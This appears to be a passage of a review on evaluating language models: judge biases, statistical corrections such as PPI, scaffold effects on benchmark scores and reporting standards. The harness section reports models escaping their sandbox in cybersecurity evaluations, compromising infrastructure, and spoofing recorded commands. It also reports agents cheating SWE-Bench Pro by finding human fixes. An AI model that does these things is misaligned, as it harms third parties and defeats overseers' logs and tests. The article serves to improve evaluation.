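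The evidence is thin because it covers only one judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B small enough to run on a laptop, and ten original answers per language. The edits may also differ in difficulty between languages, since one of them removes capitalised words and the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters. The weak result in Swahili is plausible, but it is little evidence of how frontier judges perform. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests on a multilingual set of answer pairs, reasoning raised Qwen 3 4B's average score from 75.6 to 84.5, so even a small judge's performance in other languages depends on how the evaluator runs it.

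### Biases of human raters

People may have some of the same biases. The students in Feng and colleagues' study often gave conflicting verdicts when the order of the answers changed. GDPval's experts penalised poor formatting, and Soumik's two raters may have slightly preferred markdown.

Human graders seldom mark their own work, whereas a developer's model often judges a comparison that includes itself or related models. Different people also have different biases, which partly cancel out when an evaluator averages their ratings, while repeated calls to the same judge repeat the same biases. A single model can therefore be more consistent than any one person and still give a less accurate ranking than a group of people.

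### Effects on rankings

Like a change of scaffold, a judge's bias reverses the ranking of two models only if it favours the weaker model by more than the true gap between them.

| Bias | Condition for changing the ranking | Effect otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One model's answers come first more often | With both orders, win rates move towards 50% |
| Length and style | The models write at different lengths or format their answers differently | Similar effect on every score |
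| Self-preference | The comparison includes the judge or a model related to it | None if all models are equally unrelated to the judge |
| Leniency | The judge misses more of one model's errors than another's | Scores rise and gaps shrink |
| Source labels | The labels are visible and differ between models | Similar effect on every score |
| Language | The models answer in different languages, or errors in one language favour a particular model | Results become noisier and gaps usually shrink |

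Models' answers nearly always differ in length and formatting, so those biases are likely to affect rankings. Leniency is the bias most likely to leave rankings unchanged, if the sample is large enough to detect the smaller gaps between scores.

Self-preference can change a ranking even when many judges vote. In Ansari and colleagues' results, with all eight judges included, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks fourth with an average place of 4.30, and Claude Sonnet 5 ranks fifth with 4.39. Without each model's vote for itself, Sonnet averages 4.47 and Sol 4.67, so the two swap places.

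## Correcting scores for judge error

A judge's errors distort comparisons in a predictable way. If a judge accepts a share s of good outputs and rejects a share t of bad ones, a system whose outputs are good a fraction q of the time gets an expected score of

m = qs + (1 − q)(1 − t)

The first term is the good outputs that the judge accepts, and the second is the bad outputs that it accepts by mistake. With s = 0.96 and t = 0.25, roughly the rates of the lenient judges in AICET's study, systems with true qualities of 60% and 80% score

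0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 87.6%

0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 91.8%

The 20-point gap shrinks to 4.2 points. The judge multiplies every gap by s + t − 1, which is 0.21 here. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate.

### Inverting the formula

An evaluator who knows s and t can solve the equation for the true quality:

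q = (m + t − 1)/(s + t − 1)

A score of 91.8% then gives (0.918 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21 = 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. People label a sample of outputs, which gives estimates of s and t, and the judge grades a much larger set. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

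[m(1 − m)/N + (1 − q)²t(1 − t)/n₀ + q²s(1 − s)/n₁]/(s + t − 1)²

where N is the number of outputs that only the judge grades, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the human-labelled sample.

The denominator makes the correction unstable when s + t is close to 1. Suppose the lenient judge grades 5,000 outputs from the 80% system and people label another 500, of which 100 are bad. The corrected score has a standard error of 5.9 points, compared with 1.8 points for the 500 human labels alone, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Even if s and t were known exactly, the corrected score would still have a standard error of 1.8 points. When s + t equals 1, the judge gives every system the same expected score, and no formula can recover the differences between systems.

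If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, the formula can beat human labels alone only when that accuracy exceeds about 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. The result depends on the task as well as the judge, since the older GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions.

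### Error rates that differ between models

The inverse formula also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the models it compares. Suppose Alder's true quality is 80% and Birch's is 70%. The judge accepts 96% of both models' good outputs, but it rejects 25% of Alder's bad outputs and only 10% of Birch's, perhaps because it often makes the same mistakes as Birch. The evaluator measures the error rates on Alder's outputs and uses them for both models.

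| | True quality | Judge's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80% | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| Birch | 70% | 94.2% | 91.4% |

The judge wrongly puts Birch ahead by 2.4 points, and the correction increases that false lead to 11.4.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this on MMLU-Pro's biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from Mistral Large, the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

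Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Comparing J between models beforehand can also miss the problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

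### Reducing the judge's errors

The other approach is to make the judge more accurate in the first place, which also makes any later correction more stable.

| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | Extra cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging both orders | Position bias | A second call per pair | Biases unrelated to order |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Hasty verdicts | Longer replies | Errors the judge cannot detect |
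| Itemised rubric | Vague or shifting standards | Writing good criteria | Self-preference, and qualities missing from the rubric |
| Reference answer | Acceptance of wrong answers | Finding a correct answer | Errors in the reference |
| Panel of different judges | One model's particular biases | A call for each judge | Errors that the judges share |
| Regression on length | Preference for longer answers | No extra calls | Other biases |
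| Repeated judging | Random variation | Several calls per item | All consistent biases |

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a baseline with an unmodified prompt. The main results compare the baseline with four others: judging each pair in both orders, a five-part rubric, step-by-step reasoning, and a combination of all three. Conflicting verdicts from the two orders counted as a tie. The table shows how often each judge matched human verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

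| Judge | Baseline | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combination clearly helped Claude (11.5 points) and Gemini Flash (7.5 points), and both gains stayed significant after correcting for 20 comparisons. Claude's 7.3-point gain from reasoning stayed significant after that correction in one of two statistical tests. The evidence for Llama's 4.5-point gain is weaker. Nothing clearly helped GPT-4o or Gemini Pro, although tests on this sample could easily have missed effects below 4 or 5 points.

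The results were different on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal.

| Judge | Baseline | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
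| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

Judging both orders lowered every judge's score here because a tie is always wrong when one answer is better. On MT-Bench, people called 24% of the pairs ties. Gemini Flash called 4% of them ties at baseline and 16% with the combination, so part of its gain may have come from matching human ties. Claude's share of ties fell from 24% to 12%, so its gain must have another cause. Where ties are impossible, an evaluator can count conflicting verdicts as half a win for each answer, which still removes the average advantage of coming first.

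Reasoning was the safest single change, since it never lowered agreement on either benchmark. It also reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, where 0 means no preference. However, GPT-4o's preference for longer answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26, so a prompt that reduces one bias can increase another.

The evidence for using reference answers is stronger when a question has one correct answer, as in Chandak and colleagues' tests of answer matching. Rubrics help people see why an output lost marks, but Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even when a program could check the criteria.

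Verga and colleagues proposed panels of judges from different model families in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority verdict is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is still right only 80% of the time. Real panels probably fall somewhere in between, since models from different companies share many mistakes. Running one judge repeatedly is closer to the second case.

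In 2024, AlpacaEval introduced a correction for length. A regression estimates how much differences in length affect the judge's verdicts, then calculates the win rate the model would have if both answers were equally long. This removes a bias only if length has nothing to do with quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that modelling length helped on LLMBar, where extra length was mostly a distraction. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, longer summaries got higher human ratings (correlation 0.79), and the correction made it harder to identify the best ones.

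### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, does not require the evaluator to know which biases a judge has. The judge grades a large set of outputs, and people grade a small random sample that the judge has graded too. The average difference between the human and judge verdicts in that sample then corrects the judge's score on the large set:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the sample

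Suppose a judge passes 91.5% of the large set, and on the sample it passes 91.8% while people pass 80.0%. The corrected estimate is 91.5 + (80.0 − 91.8) = 79.7%.

A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore adds a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is higher when the judge's verdicts correlate more strongly with the human ones. The table compares the methods for a system with a true quality of 80%, using 500 human labels and 5,000 further judge verdicts. It includes a hypothetical judge that is much better at catching bad outputs.

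| | Lenient judge | Accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 96% | 95% |
| Bad outputs rejected | 25% | 90% |
| Standard error, human labels alone | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Standard error, inverse formula | 5.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error, PPI | 1.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Standard error, PPI++ | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Human labels needed for the same precision as PPI++ | 547 | 1,290 |

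The last row comes from a formula for the effective number of labels:

effective labels = n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of outputs, and ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. For the accurate judge, ρ² is 0.67, so 500 labels are worth 500/(1 − 0.67 × 0.91), or about 1,290. For the lenient judge, ρ² is only 0.09. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4. In simulations, a judge at that threshold made the human labels worth about 1.5 times as many. Below about 0.2, a judge is probably not worth using.

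Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used 10% of the human votes, or 41 to 49 per pair of models, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the answers. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the inverse formula, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The human votes alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula. The judges had values of J between 0.14 and 0.46, so they added little or no information, and PPI++ could only limit the harm from their errors.

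### Why agreement does not replace correction

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees well with people can still rank models wrongly. A judge with 85% agreement can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so agreement alone guarantees a correct ranking only when the true gap exceeds 30 points. Even so, evaluators often check that a judge agrees well with people and then treat its scores as if people had given them.

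Collecting more verdicts narrows the interval around the raw score but leaves the bias, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the true value. In Lee, Zeng and colleagues' simulation, nominal 95% intervals around raw scores almost never contained the true value, while intervals based on the inverse formula contained it about 95% of the time. Arawjo simulated tests between systems of equal quality. Even when the judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81, a biased judge produced a false difference in about 37% of tests, instead of the intended 5%. For ratings on a scale, false differences were most common when agreement was high, probably because a small consistent bias reaches statistical significance more easily when the judge makes little random error.

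PPI can correct a bias that nobody has noticed. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, with simulated data, a new prompt improved written feedback by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but also made it shorter. The judge looked trustworthy by the usual standard, with an agreement score of 0.83 out of 1, but it gave longer text higher scores, and its raw scores put the new prompt 0.08 points behind. After people labelled 15 outputs from each version, PPI put the new prompt 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

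The correction depends on the quality of the sample of human labels. People should label outputs chosen at random, and the evaluator must not use the same outputs to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then seem more accurate than it is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system and treats 15 as the minimum. Unell and colleagues' Metric Match does not choose a plain random sample. It compares several random subsets and keeps the one that looks most representative. Some extensions relax the requirement for random sampling. For example, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers leaderboards that use earlier votes to decide which models people should compare next.

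PPI also needs new labels for each model. The lenient judge overstates the score of an 80% system by 11.8 points but that of a 60% system by 27.6, so a correction measured on one would be wrong for the other. The inverse formula works across models with different shares of good outputs, provided s and t stay the same. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, but lets them vary between kinds of output.

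### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. If the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers are, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is then worth at most

1/(1 − 0.5) = 2

labels, so the judge can at most halve the number that people must provide.

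A strong model makes few mistakes for a judge to find. When a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes every answer is also right 95% of the time, although its verdicts contain no information. A judge whose accuracy is 95% or lower makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades.

With unlimited verdicts, the accurate judge in the earlier example makes each human label worth 3.1 labels when the model's true quality is 80%. If the model improves to 95% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge is right on 94.75% of the answers, but each human label is worth only 1.7. Judges therefore save fewer human labels as models improve, unless the judges improve too.

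The proof assumes that people and the judge give pass-or-fail verdicts, that people label a random sample, and that the correction method is unbiased. It also treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which questions it is more likely to get wrong. Dorner and colleagues proved the same limit for PPI++ when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict, under a similar condition on its accuracy.

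In their experiments, the possible savings were often well below the limit. On MMLU, pass-or-fail verdicts more than doubled the effective number of labels only when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts did not do so for any of the six models. Using the judge's probabilities helped somewhat, and the gain slightly exceeded a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B graded Llama 3 70B. All these models are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models an evaluator uses.

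The limit does not apply when grading is much easier than doing the task. For example, a judge with a correct reference answer may make far fewer mistakes than the model it grades. If it makes half as many, the maximum rises from two to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, to 20. A specialised judge, or one that can run tests, could have the same advantage. When checking the work is no easier than doing it, most of the cost of human grading remains.

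## Choosing and reporting a harness and a judge

The right harness for an evaluation depends on the question that the evaluator wants to answer.

| Question | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does better under the same conditions? | One standard scaffold for every model | The scaffold may suit some models better than others |
| How much can a model achieve? | The best scaffold found for each model | Effort may be unequal, and tuning can fit the benchmark |
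| Does a ranking hold in other scaffolds? | A grid of models and scaffolds | High cost, and results that depend on the scaffolds chosen |
| How will a product behave in use? | The exact configuration that users will get | The result applies only to that configuration |

### A standard scaffold for every model

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, tests every model on its coding dashboard in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only the command line. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares some of these scores with those from CAIS's own Codex runs and with the developers' published figures.

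| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2 but trails it by 4.3 points in the developers' figures. With 731 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 10.5-point swing. Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex raised the score of the smallest GPT model, Nano, by 14.7 points, but raised that of the largest, GPT-5.4, by only 4.2.

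Equal conditions can therefore still be unfair. The argument for a standard scaffold is that it supports a narrow claim others can check, and that nobody has tuned it for one of the competitors. Rankings may also be more stable than scores. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but mostly kept the models in the same order. This is reassuring for models whose scores are far apart, but less so for close rivals like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

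How much work the harness does also matters. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues compared a production-style harness, which made every critical decision, with a slim one that left those decisions to the model. The models tied in the production-style harness but performed differently in the slim one. However, the slim harness also required the model to copy out its final records, so a weak model could fail because of copying errors as well as bad decisions.

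Epoch AI uses the same documented settings for all models on the benchmarks it runs itself. It keeps each model's default temperature, leaves the system prompt empty, runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond, and publishes standard errors and most of its logs. These records help when evaluators report different scores for the same model. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed, but says such gaps are hard to explain because other evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature.

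Even uniform settings favour some models. Epoch AI sends requests to OpenAI's models in the Chat Completions format, although it notes in its newsletter that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from the newer Responses format.

### The best scaffold for each model

Developers often publish scores from their own scaffolds, which can be much higher than scores from a standard one. Zhang and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified scores for Grok 4 of 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in the scaffold built by xAI, the model's developer. For this reason, Epoch AI recommends using leading products to find out what frontier AI can do.

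However, a native scaffold is not always the best. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 from Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, which ranks agent-model pairs. Of the nine, Anthropic's Claude Code came last with 58.0%, and ForgeCode, from another company, came first with 79.8%.

Some of that 21.8-point gap may come from tuning scaffolds to the benchmark's public tasks. Tuning effort can also differ between models. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the others.

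An evaluator can limit both problems by giving every model the same tuning budget, tuning on separate tasks, and running the final test only after the scaffold is final. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal elicitation, because engineers may know how one model behaves better than they know another. But when the question is whether a model can do a task at all, tuning its scaffold well matters more than tuning every model's scaffold equally.

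### A grid of models and scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues set the minimum for a grid at two models in two scaffolds, with the same tasks, environment, grading script, API settings and stopping rules. They recommend reporting the variance across scaffolds, the variance across models, the ratio between them and the number of pairs of models that change places. They also recommend a measure of the interaction between model and scaffold called partial eta squared:

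η²ₚ = SS_interaction/(SS_interaction + SS_error)

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. After removing the average effects of model and scaffold, the formula gives the interaction's share of the remaining variation and counts the rest as error. Zhang and colleagues warn that this share tends to be too high in small grids, and that a high value does not necessarily mean that any models changed rank.

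Counting reversals can mislead because two equally good models will often change places by chance. Six of nine comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' grid were reversals, but some of the leads were as small as half a point. Reporting a confidence interval for each lead makes the count more informative.

Cost is the main practical objection. The final runs of Zhang and colleagues' nine combinations cost $216 in model charges, but a single run of GPT-6 Astra in DeepSeek Harness on Terminal-Bench 4, a newer benchmark, cost about $1,256. An evaluator can save money by running all the models in one scaffold and then rerunning only the closest contenders in a second.

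The result also depends on which scaffolds the evaluator includes. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody has a standard measure of how different two scaffolds are. Preregistration, which Starace used, at least prevents an evaluator from choosing the scaffolds after seeing the scores.

### The configuration that users will get

A company that plans to release an agent needs to test the combination of model, scaffold, system prompt and permissions it will release. Gertler and colleagues describe an example from OpenAI, whose models broke out of their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. OpenAI later built a test for this behaviour. In preliminary experiments, the measured tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when the models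 ran in a production harness with its system prompt. The figure comes from OpenAI and covers one test, but it shows that results from a research harness could be badly wrong for a product, and that results from a production harness could be just as wrong for a research setting.

The drawback is that products change often, so a result for last month's configuration may not apply to this month's. Gertler and colleagues therefore propose recording the harness as well as the score. Each release would have 12 required fields, including the version, the paired model and the parts that may change. Each run would add three: the configuration at the start, any important changes during the run and the state at the end.

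An agent that can edit its own harness might also be able to edit the record, so Gertler and colleagues want the log kept where the agent cannot write to it. Even that may not be enough, because an independent investigation of the OpenAI incident found that agents had shared ways of making the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained this spoofing, all of it on a small scale.

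### Capability scores as lower bounds

Safety evaluators often want to know whether a model could do something dangerous, such as attack a computer network. A success shows that the model can do the task in at least one harness. A failure shows only that it did not succeed in the harness that the evaluator used. If H₀ is that harness and B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, then

highest B(M, H) over all harnesses ≥ B(M, H₀)

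Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33% with little elicitation to 62.2% with much more. METR accordingly treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

The inequality holds for true success rates, so a measured score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine. CAIS found that agents on SWE-Bench Pro could look up the human fix in the project's history or on GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's main addresses, but warns that stronger models may find other ways to cheat. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates what a model can do, so an evaluator should rerun the winning scaffold before reporting its score.

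Lower bounds are a poor basis for ranking models. If one model can solve at least 64% of tasks and another at least 56%, the second may still be more capable. The lower-bound argument also doesn't apply to how often a model misbehaves, because a rate measured in one harness can be too high or too low for another. For example, OpenAI's research harness produced a much higher rate of attacks than its production harness did.

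### What published papers disclose

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how well academic papers describe the systems they test. It identified 18,574 papers, mostly from January 2022 to April 2026, that evaluated language models on applied work such as medicine, law and coding. For 12,668 of these, it used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare the best model in the paper with the best one available at the time of testing. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale and puts GPT-5 at 150.

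The median paper was 10.45 points behind the frontier (10.85 in an earlier version of the audit). The frontier advanced by about 12.5 points a year over most of the period, so this gap is about ten months of progress. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points.

The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers do not give their test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that tests took place 180 days before publication unless the paper gave a date. Assuming 365 days reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was 3.52 points, or a little over three months. These papers may not be typical, but they suggest that much of the headline gap could come from slow publication rather than from authors choosing old models.

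The gap also depends only on which model a paper tested. A paper could run the newest model in a very poor harness and still have a gap of zero. The audit's evidence about harnesses comes from the 4,766 papers whose full text it could read:

| Information | Share of relevant papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the tests | 18.4% |
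| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

Some authors may not have mentioned tools because they used none. Even so, readers usually cannot reconstruct the setup, yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to extract this information and checked some of its output against labels from two people. Gringras and Salahshoor did not record which judge model a paper had used.

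The proposal for VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist, suggests that journals reject papers that omit any of three items: the exact model version, whether the paper's claims are about frontier models or a cheaper tier, and, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. Most authors could report all three in about two sentences.

### Standards for harnesses and judges

Zhang and colleagues' Harness Card asks for more detail about the scaffold and its environment. It has seven parts.

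| Part | Main information to disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Container, file and network access, time and step limits |
| Tools | List of tools, their descriptions and the format of errors |
| Context | Window size, shortening, retrieval and memory |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries, delegation and stopping rule |
| Observability | Logs, saved states and whether others can audit failures |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks and tests |
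| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets and human approval |

The card's minimum fields omit the API provider, reasoning effort, number of runs and cost, all of which can change a score or its meaning. Gorinova and colleagues would also require the versions of the benchmark and its environment, and at least one extra run that changes something other than the model.

Companies may object that a full description gives away their designs. Gertler and colleagues reply that the public record can leave out source code and private prompts, as long as authorised auditors can inspect them. They expect pressure on companies to come from leaderboards that reject incomplete entries and from large customers who refuse to buy without a record.

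For judges, Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol before deployment:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Judge each pair in both orders and report how far the first answer's win rate is from one half.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the provider does not return a saved verdict.
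4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that the deviation in step 2 is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

A judge could pass all five steps and still be unsuitable, because the protocol leaves out the position flip rate, any test for self-preference and a human-graded sample from the new task. An evaluator should add all three.

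### A short reporting list

The table combines these proposals into ten items and applies them to the score of 50.5% that CAIS published for GPT-5.4.

| Item | What to report | The GPT-5.4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Name, exact version and any changes | Terminus-2, no version |
| Tools | Tools, network access and visible files | Command line only, GitHub blocked, project history hidden |
| Limits | Time, steps, tokens, context and memory | 100 minutes, 8 processors and 16 GB per task, no step or token limit given |
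| Provider | Model version, API provider and request format | Model name only |
| Effort | Reasoning setting and temperature | "xhigh" reasoning, no temperature |
| Runs | Tasks, attempts per task, handling of errors and standard error | 731 tasks, nothing else |
| Cost | Tokens and money per task | Missing |
| Grader | Type, version and known faults | The benchmark's tests, before the 2026 repairs |
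| Judge prompt | Full prompt, judge model and settings | Not applicable |
| Human validation | Agreement with people, and error rates on good and bad outputs | No check of the tests' verdicts |

CAIS discloses more than most evaluators, especially about hardware, but the gaps still matter. When it ran GPT-5.4 in Codex to reproduce OpenAI's figure of 57.7%, it got 54.7%. Chance could explain the difference, but so could a different version of Codex, a different token limit or the blocked websites. Readers can't tell which without the number of runs and the missing settings for both scores. The entry for the grader matters most for interpreting the score, because OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

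### Whether a model has an ability of its own

One view is that "the model's ability" has no meaning apart from a harness. Gorinova and colleagues argue that comparing two scores means comparing two systems. Training makes a model even harder to separate from its harness because, as Gertler and colleagues point out, developers train models with particular harnesses.

The opposite view starts from the fact that a trained model can keep much of its performance when it is moved to another harness. Zhang and colleagues accept that a deployed agent combines a model with a harness, but argue that anyone choosing between models still needs to isolate what the model contributes. On this view, a model's ability is its pattern of results across many harnesses, and a single score is one sample from that pattern.

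The second view works when one model's lead is much larger than the interaction between model and scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by at least 42 points in all four shared scaffolds, so it is reasonable to call it the more able model at those tasks without naming a scaffold. But Astra's margin over Claude Opus 5 varied so much between scaffolds that a customer who uses OpenHands would have little reason to rely on an average across scaffolds.
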